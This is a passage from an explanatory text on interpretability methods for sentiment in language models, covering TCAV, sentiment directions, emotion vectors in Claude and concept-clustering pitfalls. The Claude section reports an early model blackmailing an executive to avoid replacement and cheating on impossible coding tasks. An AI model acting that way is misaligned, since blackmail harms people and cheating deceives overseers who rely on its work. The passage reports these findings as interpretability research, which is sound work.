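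The examples used to build a CAV may share more than the intended concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because of the suits in the CEO pictures. A CAV for negative sentiment could similarly reflect a subject that the negative sentences have in common. Even a random set of examples produces a CAV, so finding one does not by itself show that the model uses sentiment.

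### The TCAV score

Testing with CAVs (TCAV) checks whether the output responds to the direction. It uses the class score, the raw number that a classifier computes for a label before converting it into a probability. The sensitivity of a text x to the CAV v is

S(x) = gradient(x) · v

The gradient lists how quickly the class score changes with each coordinate of the text's vector. If S(x) is positive, moving the vector slightly in the concept's direction raises the class score. The TCAV score is the share of texts for which this happens:

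TCAV = number of texts with S(x) > 0 / number of texts

Take five reviews that a classifier labels as negative, with these invented gradients and the CAV (0.6, 0.8):

| Review | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.80 |
| C | (2, −1) | 0.40 |
| D | (−1, 0.5) | −0.20 |
| E | (1, −0.7) | 0.04 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The gradients differ because the rest of the network is not linear. If it were, every text would have the same gradient and the score could only be 0 or 1.

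The score does not reflect the size of the effect, so review E counts as much as review B. It also measures only the effect of a tiny step, and a larger one might have a different effect.

A meaningless direction should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it, so its TCAV score should average 0.5. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the whole procedure with different random examples, typically 500 times, and accept a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5.

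### Sentiment in a toxicity classifier

*Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) used TCAV to test a RoBERTa model that detects toxic comments. The model was trained on more than 1.8 million online comments and gives separate scores for general toxicity and several subtypes.

The researchers took adjectives from a sentiment lexicon scored by people and divided them into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Each category had 100 common adjectives that can describe people. The researchers put each adjective into the sentence "They are ___", which adds almost no other meaning.

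They also used two control concepts. One consisted of random tweets, which should not matter for any label. The other put profane words into the same sentence, which should matter for several labels. They made 100 CAVs for each concept and tested each one on 1,000 random tweets. The table shows the average TCAV scores.

| Label | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive | Profane | Random |
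|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Insult | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Obscene | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Sexually explicit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Identity attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Threat | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier responded to negative sentiment for the toxicity and insult labels but not for the other four. This is reasonable, because a threat or an obscenity doesn't have to contain a negative adjective.

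The random tweets scored 0 rather than 0.5 because Nejadgholi and colleagues computed their CAVs differently. Each CAV was the average of 50 examples' vectors, with no random examples subtracted, so it also contained whatever ordinary sentences have in common. The scores are therefore meaningful only when compared with the random control. A score of 0 means that a step towards the examples did not raise the class score for any of the tweets, so the concept may have no effect or may lower the class score.

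As a check, the researchers added the example sentences to random tweets and measured the change in probability. Very negative sentences raised the probability of toxicity by an average of 0.22 and negative ones by 0.12, while the other three categories changed it by 0.01 or less. These results match the TCAV scores on which categories matter, but not on how much they matter. For very negative words, "insult" had a higher TCAV score than "toxicity", yet its probability rose by only 0.17.

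Nejadgholi and colleagues also combined the very negative and very positive adjectives into one deliberately incoherent concept. Adding its sentences raised the probability of toxicity by 0.11, almost as much as adding the negative sentences did, but its TCAV score was only 0.01. They consider this an advantage of TCAV, because the score is high only for a concept that the classifier has learned as a coherent feature.

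The same result calls for caution when applying TCAV to word clusters. A cluster of "good", "bad", "great" and "awful" could also score near 0, because averaging partly cancels the vectors of opposites. A low score would then not show that the classifier ignores those words.

### Sentiment about groups of people

Nejadgholi and colleagues then replaced "They" with the names of seven groups, as in "Immigrants are ___", and used "These people" and "These things" for comparison. The table shows the scores for the toxicity label.

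| Subject | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These people | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Trans people | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

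Only negative words raised the classifier's toxicity rating for comments about "these people", but both praise and negative words raised it for comments about gay people, Black people and Muslims. The classifier made the opposite error with disabled people, hardly responding to negative words about them. It treated comments about "these things" as harmless whatever the adjective.

Scores for other labels also depended on the group. The classifier associated sentences about gay people with sexually explicit content at every level of sentiment, and only sentences about Muslims had a noticeable score for threats.

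The researchers conclude that the classifier relies too heavily on the names of groups and that even strong praise can't cancel their effect. They write that "Black people are wonderful" would make the classifier more likely to label a comment as toxic, as an identity attack and as an insult. Their scores support the claims about toxicity and identity attacks but not the one about insults, because very positive words about Black people scored 0 for insults.

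The classifier's developers had already trained it to reduce bias, and it did well on a competition measure that compares results across groups. The TCAV results show that such a classifier can still treat the same adjective differently depending on whom it describes. Nejadgholi and colleagues recommend adding praise of gay people, Black people and Muslims to the training data, along with very negative comments about disabled people.

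High scores for praise don't show that the classifier associates praise itself with toxicity, because the name of the group may account for all of the effect. Each CAV averages whole sentences, so the direction for "Black people are wonderful" reflects both the name and the adjective. Kim and colleagues' relative CAVs could separate the two, because the linear classifier is trained on two related concepts instead of one concept and random examples. Here, the two sets could be praise of Black people and neutral statements about Black people, so that both contain the name.

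The experiment also used only one sentence pattern. Nejadgholi and colleagues say that the test can reveal bias but can't certify that a classifier is fair.

### Do the scores stay the same from run to run?

For toxicity, negative adjectives had an average TCAV score of 0.47 across 100 CAVs, but the scores had a standard deviation of 0.26. The CAVs differed only in which 50 adjectives the program happened to pick from the same set of 100.

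Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) studied another source of variation, the random examples on the other side of the boundary from the concept examples, in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. They warn that an analyst might get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and so draw different conclusions about the same model and concept.

In the example with five reviews, suppose a new set of random sentences turns the CAV by about seven degrees, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.87). Review E's sensitivity changes from 0.04 to −0.11. Only E's sign changes, but this lowers the TCAV score from 0.8 to 0.6.

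The CAV becomes more stable as the number of random examples, N, increases. Wenkmann and Garreau prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The TCAV score doesn't always become more stable, because when a text's true sensitivity is about zero, even a tiny remaining error can flip the sign of its estimated sensitivity.

They found this in a BERT model that classifies film reviews, using positive, negative and neutral adjectives as the concepts. At one layer, they fitted the variance of the TCAV score with the curve 0.329/N + 0.0226, where N is the number of random examples. This gives a standard deviation of about 0.24 with 10 random examples and 0.15 with 300. If the curve holds for larger N, adding more examples would not bring the standard deviation below 0.15.

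For a stable direction, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend computing one CAV from as many random examples as possible. They would compute it as the difference between averages, which is also much faster than training a classifier. When the goal is a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the examples among many runs and averaging the results. Averaging 25 independent runs would reduce a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.03.

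In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) argue against dividing the examples, because a CAV computed from fewer examples is noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. Suppose a text's sensitivity is two standard deviations above zero when the CAV uses all the examples. About 98 per cent of such CAVs would give the text a positive sensitivity. Splitting the examples into four batches doubles the noise, so the sensitivity is only one standard deviation above zero and the figure falls to 84 per cent.

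They propose replacing each text's vote of 0 or 1 with a graded one:

vote = Φ(S(x) / τ(x))

Here τ(x) is the standard deviation of the text's sensitivity across possible CAVs, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If τ is 0.2 for review E, its vote changes from 0.58 to 0.29 when the CAV turns, instead of from 1 to 0. A text with a sensitivity far from zero still gets a vote close to 0 or 1.

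Another setting of the same formula gives the same average as the split method with about a third less variance, provided the sensitivities follow a normal distribution. The graded vote keeps information that the plain count discards, so it looks like an improvement. But Schnoor and colleagues tested it on photographs of birds, so how well it works for sentiment in text is less certain.

Neither remedy helps if the concept's examples are badly chosen. Wenkmann and Garreau cite research showing that different example sets for the same concept can produce quite different CAVs. They also cite Nicolson and colleagues (2025), who found that a concept's direction changes from layer to layer and overlaps with those of related concepts. A sentiment score can therefore be repeatable and still partly measure something other than sentiment.

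### Is sentiment a single direction?

TCAV tests a direction that researchers have constructed, which may not match how the model organises sentiment. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) asked whether language models have a single direction that runs from negative to positive sentiment. They studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two model families that are small by today's standards.

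"Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models" filled the template "I thought this movie was ___, I ___ed it" with positive or negative words and collected the model's vectors for the adjectives. It then computed a sentiment direction from these vectors in five ways. One subtracted the average vector of the negative adjectives from that of the positive ones, and another trained a linear classifier. A third used k-means with two clusters and took the line from one centre to the other.

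K-means separated praise from criticism here, although it tends to mix them when it groups a whole vocabulary. It probably separated them because the words were all adjectives judging a film in the same sentence, which left sentiment as the main difference. The result also shows that clusters and directions are closely related, because any two cluster centres define a direction.

In GPT-2's first layer, the five directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with each other, while a random direction was almost at right angles to all of them. The k-means direction also responded to negation, whereas a sentiment lexicon gives a word the same score whether or not it is negated. In "You never fail", the vector for "fail" starts on the negative side and moves to the positive side in later layers. In 27 examples of this kind, the k-means direction showed this reversal 96 per cent of the time.

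Tigges and colleagues tested whether the direction affects the output by pairing positive and negative film-review phrases. They ran one phrase through a Pythia model but replaced its position along the direction with the other phrase's. The table shows how often this reversed the model's judgement at the best layer for each method.

| How the direction was found | Judgements reversed |
|---|---|
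| Distributed alignment search | 53.5% |
| Difference between averages | 17.4% |
| Linear classifier | 16.8% |
| K-means | 14.8% |
| Random direction | 0.6% |

Distributed alignment search adjusts a direction until swapping positions along it changes the output as much as possible. It used the template sentences for this, so its success on real reviews is not just memorisation. The other methods did much worse, so a direction can evidently separate positive from negative words and still miss much of what the model uses.

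### Sentiment stored at commas

For the paper's best-known result, Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction from every vector at every layer of a larger Pythia model. They used film reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. It fell to 62 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76 per cent. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one point.

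They then removed the direction only from the vectors of commas. Accuracy fell by 18 points, which is 36 per cent of the above-chance accuracy and almost half of the total effect. A comma expresses no sentiment, but its vector can contain information from the words before it. The model apparently stores a summary of a phrase there and uses it later.

Another experiment used short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. The model had to predict how one of them feels about an invitation. Changing the vectors of the phrase before the comma, such as "John hates parties", reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38 per cent. Changing only the commas reduced it by 37 per cent. When the researchers used full stops and inserted irrelevant text after each phrase, the full stops became more important. With 22 extra tokens (words or word fragments), they mattered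 slightly more than the phrases.

This is a serious problem for explanations made of word lists. A list of the words a model uses to judge a review would have to include the comma, which no reader would recognise as praise or criticism. Deleting the comma wouldn't be a good test, since the model could store its summary of the sentiment at another word.

With the sentiment direction removed, the model still classified 62 per cent of the reviews correctly, so it had other information about sentiment. Tigges and colleagues also suspect that their direction may combine several more specific kinds of sentiment. Random directions are also a weak control, as in LACOAT's removal test. A better control would remove a direction that matters for something else, such as the film's genre.

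### Emotion vectors in Claude

Researchers have since divided sentiment more finely and tested much larger models. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes experiments on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud", and asked Claude to write short stories about characters who feel each emotion. They then ran the stories back through the model and extracted a typical pattern of activity for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

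In a large collection of other documents, each vector was most active in passages clearly linked to its emotion. To check that the vectors respond to more than emotional words, the researchers wrote prompts in which a user has taken Tylenol and asks for advice, varying only the dose. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. A sentiment lexicon would give all of these prompts the same score because the words don't change.

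Emotions that people consider similar also had similar vectors. Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). Claude's preferences were related to valence. When it chose between pairs from a list of 64 activities, it preferred those that activated vectors for pleasant emotions. The effects of the training that turned the model into an assistant were related to arousal. That training reduced the activity of "enthusiastic" and "exasperated", which are both intense although only the first is pleasant, and increased that of "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective".

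The researchers also steered the model by adding a vector to its internal activity, or subtracting one, while it ran. Steering with the vector for a pleasant emotion while the model read about an activity made the model prefer that activity more.

In another test, Claude acted as a company's email assistant. It learned that the company was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model used blackmail in 22 per cent of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The two vectors had the same effects on the rate of cheating in programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly.

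These effects are hard to explain with a single scale from negative to positive. "Desperate" and "nervous" are both unpleasant, but the model blackmailed more often when the researchers added "desperate" and when they reduced "nervous". "Anger" increased blackmail at moderate strength, but at high strength the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Because the effects differ, it is also unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance of the model would have produced them.

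Adding "desperate" sometimes increased cheating without any emotional language in the model's written reasoning. Counting sentiment words in the output would have missed the cause.

Anthropic calls the patterns "functional emotions" and says they don't show whether the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that even the functional description goes too far. It accepts that the vectors influence the output but argues that emotions in animals and people also reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation. As in the dispute over names for clusters, a more neutral name for the "desperate" vector wouldn't change its measured effects.

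### One axis from nine emotions

Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, returned to the single direction and tried to find it with as few labels as possible. The method uses eight emotions, such as anger, fear, joy and tenderness, plus a neutral category. It has four steps:

1. Write about 50 short passages for each category.
2. Run them through a language model and save the vector of each passage's last token.
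3. Average the vectors within each category, which gives nine centres, or centroids.
4. Use principal component analysis to find the direction along which the nine centres differ most.

Nobody labels the passages as positive or negative. Radwan expected emotions to differ mainly in how pleasant they are, and calls the result the valence axis.

For Llama 3, the axis reached an AUC of 0.772 on sentences from film reviews. The AUC is the probability that a random positive sentence scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier trained on 6,920 labelled sentences reached 0.828. Radwan says the axis recovers 93 per cent of the trained classifier's performance, but that figure includes the 0.5 that guessing gives. Subtracting 0.5 from both scores gives 0.272/0.328, or 83 per cent.

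When Radwan used only the nine emotion words, without the passages, the AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing. Useful results required at least 20 passages per emotion. A short list of emotion words, though easy to read, is therefore a poor starting point for finding this direction.

Radwan then removed the axis at every layer and measured how well three models classified the sentiment of film-review sentences.

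| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost | Points lost with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 87.96% | 82.45% | 5.5 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 84.40% | 68.58% | 15.8 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 87.61% | 50.46% | 37.2 | 0.08 |

The larger Qwen3 model's accuracy fell to chance, while Llama 3, a model of the same size, kept most of its accuracy. The direction was therefore nearly indispensable in the Qwen3 model but only moderately useful in Llama 3.

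The figures for random directions are averages of three attempts per model. The paper's claim that random directions cause a drop of "at most 0.88" points holds for these averages but not for every attempt, because the three attempts on the smaller Qwen3 model had a standard deviation of 1.24 points. With so few attempts, Radwan's estimate that the largest effect lies 196 standard deviations from chance is not meaningful, but the gap between 37 points and less than one is convincing without it.

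Radwan uses the word "causal" only for evidence from removing the axis while the model runs, not for evidence from counterfactuals. The experiment shows that accuracy depends on the axis, but not how the output would change if a review expressed a different opinion and was otherwise the same.

Adding the axis to a model's vectors steered the text written by Llama and Mistral models but not by Qwen or Gemma models. The model that lost the most accuracy when Radwan removed the axis belongs to one of the families that Radwan couldn't steer with it. A model may therefore need a direction to recognise sentiment without using it to choose what to write.

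The method also depends on valence being the largest difference between the centres. When Radwan applied it to recordings of brain activity, joy and fear ended up on the same side, so the direction seemed to reflect arousal instead. He had to use labels to find a direction for valence. The method performed at or near chance on concepts that are categories rather than matters of degree, such as types of object, so it would not replace clustering by topic.

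### What directions show that word lists don't

A sentiment direction places every word occurrence on a scale that gives both the sign and the strength of its sentiment, unlike a cluster that mixes "great" with "awful". In a language model, the same direction can give "fail" a different value after "never" and can register sentiment at a comma. Researchers can also remove the direction or add to it and measure the effect.

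Word lists show what a concept includes better than a scale does. A word's position on the scale doesn't reveal whether the word is angry, sad or merely about a sad subject. A list that contains both "awful" and "grief" suggests that the concept may mix bad films with films about loss. Lists can also separate words of praise by subject.

In language models, a direction describes the main contrast in sentiment better than a cluster does, because sentiment is a matter of degree and depends on the sentence. But the emotion vectors in Claude show that a single direction leaves out distinctions that affect behaviour. A practical explanation could use both, with clusters for the subject of a text and a direction for the opinion. Listing the word occurrences at each end of the direction, with their sentences, can show what it has captured.

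## Why can a readable cluster misdescribe the model?

A list of words can have an obvious theme and still give a false account of a classifier. This can happen in at least five ways:

- The vectors that formed the cluster come from a different embedding than the model's own.
- The cluster joins words that the model treats differently.
- The model encodes the property that the words share but doesn't use it.
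- Another number of clusters, algorithm, layer or collection of texts would have given other clusters.
- The cluster's name fits only some of its members.

A test that catches one of these errors can miss the others.

### Clusters from another embedding

Suppose an analyst clusters word2vec vectors trained on newspapers and uses the clusters to explain a classifier of film reviews. In newspapers, "explosive" often occurs near "bomb" and "device", so it may end up in a cluster about weapons. Film reviewers write about "an explosive performance", and the classifier may have learned to associate the word with positive reviews. If so, deleting "explosive" makes a positive label less likely, and the analyst would wrongly report that mentions of weapons make a positive label more likely.

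Clustering the model's own vectors prevents this mistake, but some methods transform the vectors before grouping them. VQLC, from *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026), is a successor to LACOAT by some of the same researchers. It trains a small encoder network to convert each of the model's vectors into a new one, then groups the new vectors. To test a concept, it averages the new vectors in a group and removes the direction of that average from the model's original vector.

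This assumes that a direction means the same thing before and after the conversion. Training only requires that a second network can approximately recover the original vectors from the new ones. If the encoder swapped two coordinates, the second network could swap them back, but the direction for praise in the new vectors might stand for text length in the old ones. The researchers designed the encoder to stay close to the original vectors, so the mismatch is probably much smaller than in this example.

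*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method whose encoder mixes the original vector with a transformed copy, always giving the original at least half the weight. Without this limit, the method used fewer of its available concepts.

### Words that cancel out

A simple classifier might add 2 to a review's score for "excellent", subtract 2 for "awful" and ignore all other words. It then turns the score s into a probability of a positive label with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). An analyst has a cluster containing both words and wants to know whether it matters to the classifier's prediction for the review "excellent acting, awful plot".

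| Words removed | Score | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.50 |
| "excellent" | −2 | 0.12 |
| "awful" | 2 | 0.88 |
| both | 0 | 0.50 |

Removing the whole cluster doesn't change the score, so T-EBAnO's influence index would be 0, even though the classifier uses no other words. Removing the words one at a time changes the score by −2 and +2, which shows that both matter. These changes average to 0, but their absolute values average to 2.

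Taking absolute values helps only if the analyst does it before the effects cancel. If "excellent acting" and "awful plot" were separate reviews, removing the cluster would change each score by 2, and the average absolute change would be 2. In a single review, the two effects cancel before the classifier produces its score.

Removing words one at a time can also miss an effect. Suppose another classifier adds 2 to a review's score if the review contains at least one word of praise. In "excellent acting, superb plot", removing either "excellent" or "superb" leaves the score at 2, while removing both lowers it to 0. An analyst therefore needs to test the cluster as a whole and its members separately. If the members have opposite effects, the analyst should split the cluster before using it in an explanation.

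### Encoded but not used

*Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this problem with a review that calls a film "a hot mess" and criticises its acting and directing. "Hot" often appears in negative reviews because of this expression. A method that looks only for patterns in the vectors might put "hot" in a concept about weather and give weather as a reason for the negative label. In the paper's hypothetical figures, removing the directing concept lowers the probability of "negative" from 90 to 60 per cent, while removing the weather concept leaves it at 90 per cent.

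A property can correlate with a classifier's labels without having any effect on them. Zhao and colleagues compare this to ice cream sales and sunburn. Both increase in hot weather, but banning ice cream would not prevent sunburn.

Language models encode many such properties because they learn to predict words in all kinds of text before being fine-tuned for one task. A film-review classifier built on BERT may still represent the difference between countries and rivers, though this rarely helps with sentiment. A clustering algorithm will find that difference if it is large enough, whether or not the classifier's final layers use it. Elazar and colleagues found, for example, that BERT encoded phrase boundaries but did not need them to predict words.

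In the "hot mess" example, the cluster would also misrepresent the word's meaning, because "hot" isn't about weather in that expression. A contextual representation might avoid this second error, but it wouldn't show whether the classifier used the word.

### One neuron, three apparent meanings

The themes that people find also depend on the texts they use. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examines what individual neurons in BERT represent. A neuron here is one of the 768 positions in the vector that BERT's last layer computes for a sentence. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and looked at the ten sentences with the highest values for each neuron.

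For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described an event, such as a battle or a record contract. In online novels, the top sentences described someone taking out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have found a clear and convincing name for the neuron that did not fit the other two.

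To find out how common this was, the researchers asked pairs of annotators whether the sentences in sets of ten had anything in common. Some sets contained the sentences with the highest values for a neuron, some contained those furthest along a random direction in the vector space, and some contained random sentences. The annotators didn't know whether a set was random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
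|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions produced just as many patterns as neurons did, so a readable set of top sentences is not good evidence that a neuron represents a concept. Neurons also averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the shape of the vector space. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours and share a theme. The four collections lie in different regions of the space, so the sentences at the far end and their theme change with the collection. Unusual sentences contribute to the effect. Among the Quora questions, the 1 per cent most distant from the rest accounted for 48 per cent of top-ten places. But the problem remained when the researchers left out the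 most distant 1 or 10 per cent.

Some directions do have a stable meaning. The researchers sorted the sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 per cent of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent showed it in all four collections. This is still far above chance, which would be less than one in a million if the collections were independent, but most of the patterns found in one collection did not hold in all four.

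The study examined neurons and directions for whole sentences, but word clusters are open to the same error because a cluster is a group of neighbours in one collection. An analyst can test for this error by forming and naming clusters on one collection, then checking which words from another collection fall into them.

The choice of K, the number of clusters, is harder to test. Yu and colleagues ran VQLC on news articles with 200, 400 and 800 clusters. Removing the matching concept from RoBERTa's vectors changed 82, 88 and 79 per cent of the predictions, respectively. All three sets did well, but each would give a reader different concepts, so the test can't show which set matches the model's own. Garg and colleagues found that their method didn't use all the concepts it was allowed. It effectively used 30 when allowed 50, and 185 when allowed 1,200.

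### A name that fits only some members

Suppose a cluster contains "actor", "cast", "performance" and "Razzie", and an analyst names it "acting". The classifier gives the first three words no weight but subtracts 3 from a review's score for "Razzie", an award for bad films. Removing the cluster's words from "the cast won a Razzie" therefore raises the score by 3. The analyst concludes that mentions of acting count against a film, which is false for any review that doesn't mention the award.

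A removal test can't reveal this error, because the cluster does affect the output. The analyst would have to test the members that fit the name separately from those that don't. Displays of clusters can make this harder by leaving out rare words. Yu and colleagues' word clouds show the 100 most frequent words in each cluster, and the language models that judged the clusters were usually given at most ten.

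People also differ in how readily they find a theme. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' experiment, one annotator reported 23 patterns for 40 directions, and another reported 40 patterns for 25 directions. Some cluster names may therefore reflect the annotator more than the words.

### Choosing concepts by their effect

One response to these problems is to find groups in the model's vectors and then rank them by how much they affect the output. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) does this in three steps.

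**Finding concepts.** The program collects excerpts from texts to which the classifier gives the same label and saves their vectors from its last layer before the output. It then uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which writes every vector as a sum of a few shared concept vectors:

A ≈ UWᵀ

Each row of A is the vector of one excerpt, each column of W is a concept, and U contains the amount of each concept in each excerpt. None of these numbers may be negative, so the researchers added a step to their RoBERTa classifiers that replaces negative values in the excerpt vectors with zero. For example, if the concepts are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), an excerpt with the vector (2, 1, 3) contains 2 of the first and 1 of the second. An excerpt can therefore belong to several concepts, whereas k-means assigns each excerpt to one cluster.

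**Ranking them.** The program changes the amounts of the concepts at random, many times over, and records the classifier's output Y. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index:

S(i) = average variance of Y when only concept i changes / variance of Y when all concepts change

Suppose each concept is on or off with equal probability. If "excellent" and "awful" belong to separate concepts with effects of +2 and −2, the variance of Y is 2. Changing either concept alone gives a variance of 1, so each has an index of 0.5. The index doesn't depend on the sign of an effect, so opposite effects from separate concepts don't cancel.

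The index also detects effects that removing one concept at a time can miss. If Y is 2 whenever at least one of two praise concepts is on, each concept gets an index of 0.67. The two indices add up to more than 1 because the concepts' shared effect counts towards both. But sensitivity analysis can't repair a badly formed concept, even if it ranks the concepts correctly. For example, if the factorisation puts "excellent" and "awful" in one concept, switching that concept on and off has no effect on a review that contains both words.

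To show what each concept contains, the program deletes words or clauses from a text and measures how much the amount of each concept falls. The researchers then name the concepts by hand and acknowledge that different people may choose different names.

To test whether the concepts matched human ones, Jourdan and colleagues used 994 beer reviews in which people had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste. They measured overlap by F1, which is high only if a concept covers most of the marked passages and little else. In one setting, COCKATIEL averaged 47.0 and ConRAT, the best of the other methods, averaged 40.9. In another, COCKATIEL averaged 45.5 and ConRAT 23.8.

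The comparison probably favours COCKATIEL. COCKATIEL's two settings are 20 and 10 concepts, while ConRAT's appear to be excerpts of 20 and 10 words. Shorter excerpts cover less of a passage, which would explain why ConRAT's score fell so much. The researchers also searched all of COCKATIEL's concepts for the one that best matched each aspect, using the same reviews they reported scores on. As they point out, this search ignored whether the concept mattered to the classifier. The result is therefore evidence of plausibility.

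The paper tests faithfulness on film reviews by removing concepts from the classifier's vectors one at a time. Removing the concepts with the highest Sobol indices first reduced the classifier's score faster than a random order, and much faster than the reverse order. Adding concepts one at a time also worked best in the Sobol order. The paper plots these results but doesn't give the numbers. The results support the ranking, though the test resembles the ranking procedure, since both change the amounts of the concepts and observe the output.

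### Training concepts to have an effect

COCKATIEL measures effects after it has found the concepts. Zhao and colleagues' method, HI-Concept, makes the effect part of the search. It compares a text's vector with ten concept vectors, which gives ten numbers, and a small network rebuilds the text's vector from these numbers. The rest of the classifier then produces a label from the rebuilt vector. Training minimises the sum of four losses:

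- a prediction loss, which is low if the rebuilt vector leads to the same output as the original
- a regularisation loss, which is low if each concept lies close to real examples and differs from the other concepts
- a rebuilding loss, which is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt vectors
- a causal loss, which is the negative of the change in output when a concept's number is set to zero

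Because the causal loss is negative, training makes the change as large as possible. The rebuilding loss is meant to keep the vectors realistic after a concept is removed.

The table compares HI-Concept with ConceptSHAP, an earlier method with a similar design but no causal loss. "Labels reproduced" is the share of the classifier's original labels that the rebuilt vectors also produce. "Effect" is the average change in this share, in percentage points, after removing one concept.

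| Data and classifier | Labels reproduced: ConceptSHAP | Labels reproduced: HI-Concept | Effect: ConceptSHAP | Effect: HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, small transformer | 84.4% | 88.8% | 1.3 | 11.1 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 95.8% | 93.0% | 0.1 | 9.0 |
| Film reviews, Llama 7B | 18.8% | 87.9% | 1.6 | 28.7 |
| News, small transformer | 73.0% | 99.5% | 0.0 | 7.1 |
| News, BERT | 93.5% | 99.9% | 4.4 | 10.5 |
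| News, Llama 7B | 17.0% | 81.5% | 2.8 | 27.8 |

HI-Concept's concepts had a much larger effect in every case, but it is trained to produce almost exactly this result. For Llama, the difference from ConceptSHAP was also large because ConceptSHAP reproduced fewer than one in five of Llama's labels, so removing a concept could not lower its accuracy much. Principal component analysis reproduced 95 per cent of Llama's labels on film reviews and 85 per cent on news, more than HI-Concept did, but removing one of its components changed these figures by only 0.03 points.

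A more serious concern is that the effect passes through the rebuilding network, which is not part of the original classifier. Suppose that reviews that criticize the plot usually mention the running time, and that the classifier responds only to the plot. The rebuilding network could learn to infer the plot information from the running-time value. Removing the running-time concept would then change the output, although the classifier ignores running time. The causal loss would count this change in the concept's favor because it measures only the size of the change. The concept would then have the fault that the method was designed to prevent. Testing the finished concepts on the classifier's own vectors, without the rebuilding network, would remedy this.

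### Does the clustering algorithm matter?

VQLC was designed to replace hierarchical clustering, whose memory use grows with the square of the number of vectors. It keeps a codebook of 400 vectors and assigns each encoded word to the nearest one. Each codebook vector then moves towards a running average of the words assigned to it. This is close to k-means, but VQLC processes the data in small batches and trains the encoder at the same time. It also moves unused codebook vectors to words that fit their current group badly.

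Yu and colleagues measured the time and memory each method needed on film reviews with Qwen2.5, a language model from Alibaba. For 500,000 vectors, VQLC took about 9 minutes and 2.5 gigabytes of memory, and k-means took about 7 minutes and 17.5 gigabytes. Hierarchical clustering took 3.5 hours for 100,000 vectors, used 229 gigabytes for 200,000, and failed on larger sets. K-means can also run in small batches, so its memory use here partly reflects how the researchers ran it.

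To compare faithfulness, they removed the matching concept's direction from the vector that determines the label and measured how much the model's confidence changed. They used three datasets and four models, which gives 12 settings.

| Model and data | VQLC | K-means | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news | 0.749 | 0.504 | 0.748 |
| BERT, film reviews | 0.495 | 0.508 | 0.502 |
| BERT, toxicity | 0.479 | 0.482 | 0.480 |
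| RoBERTa, news | 0.726 | 0.718 | 0.722 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 0.493 | 0.499 | 0.484 |
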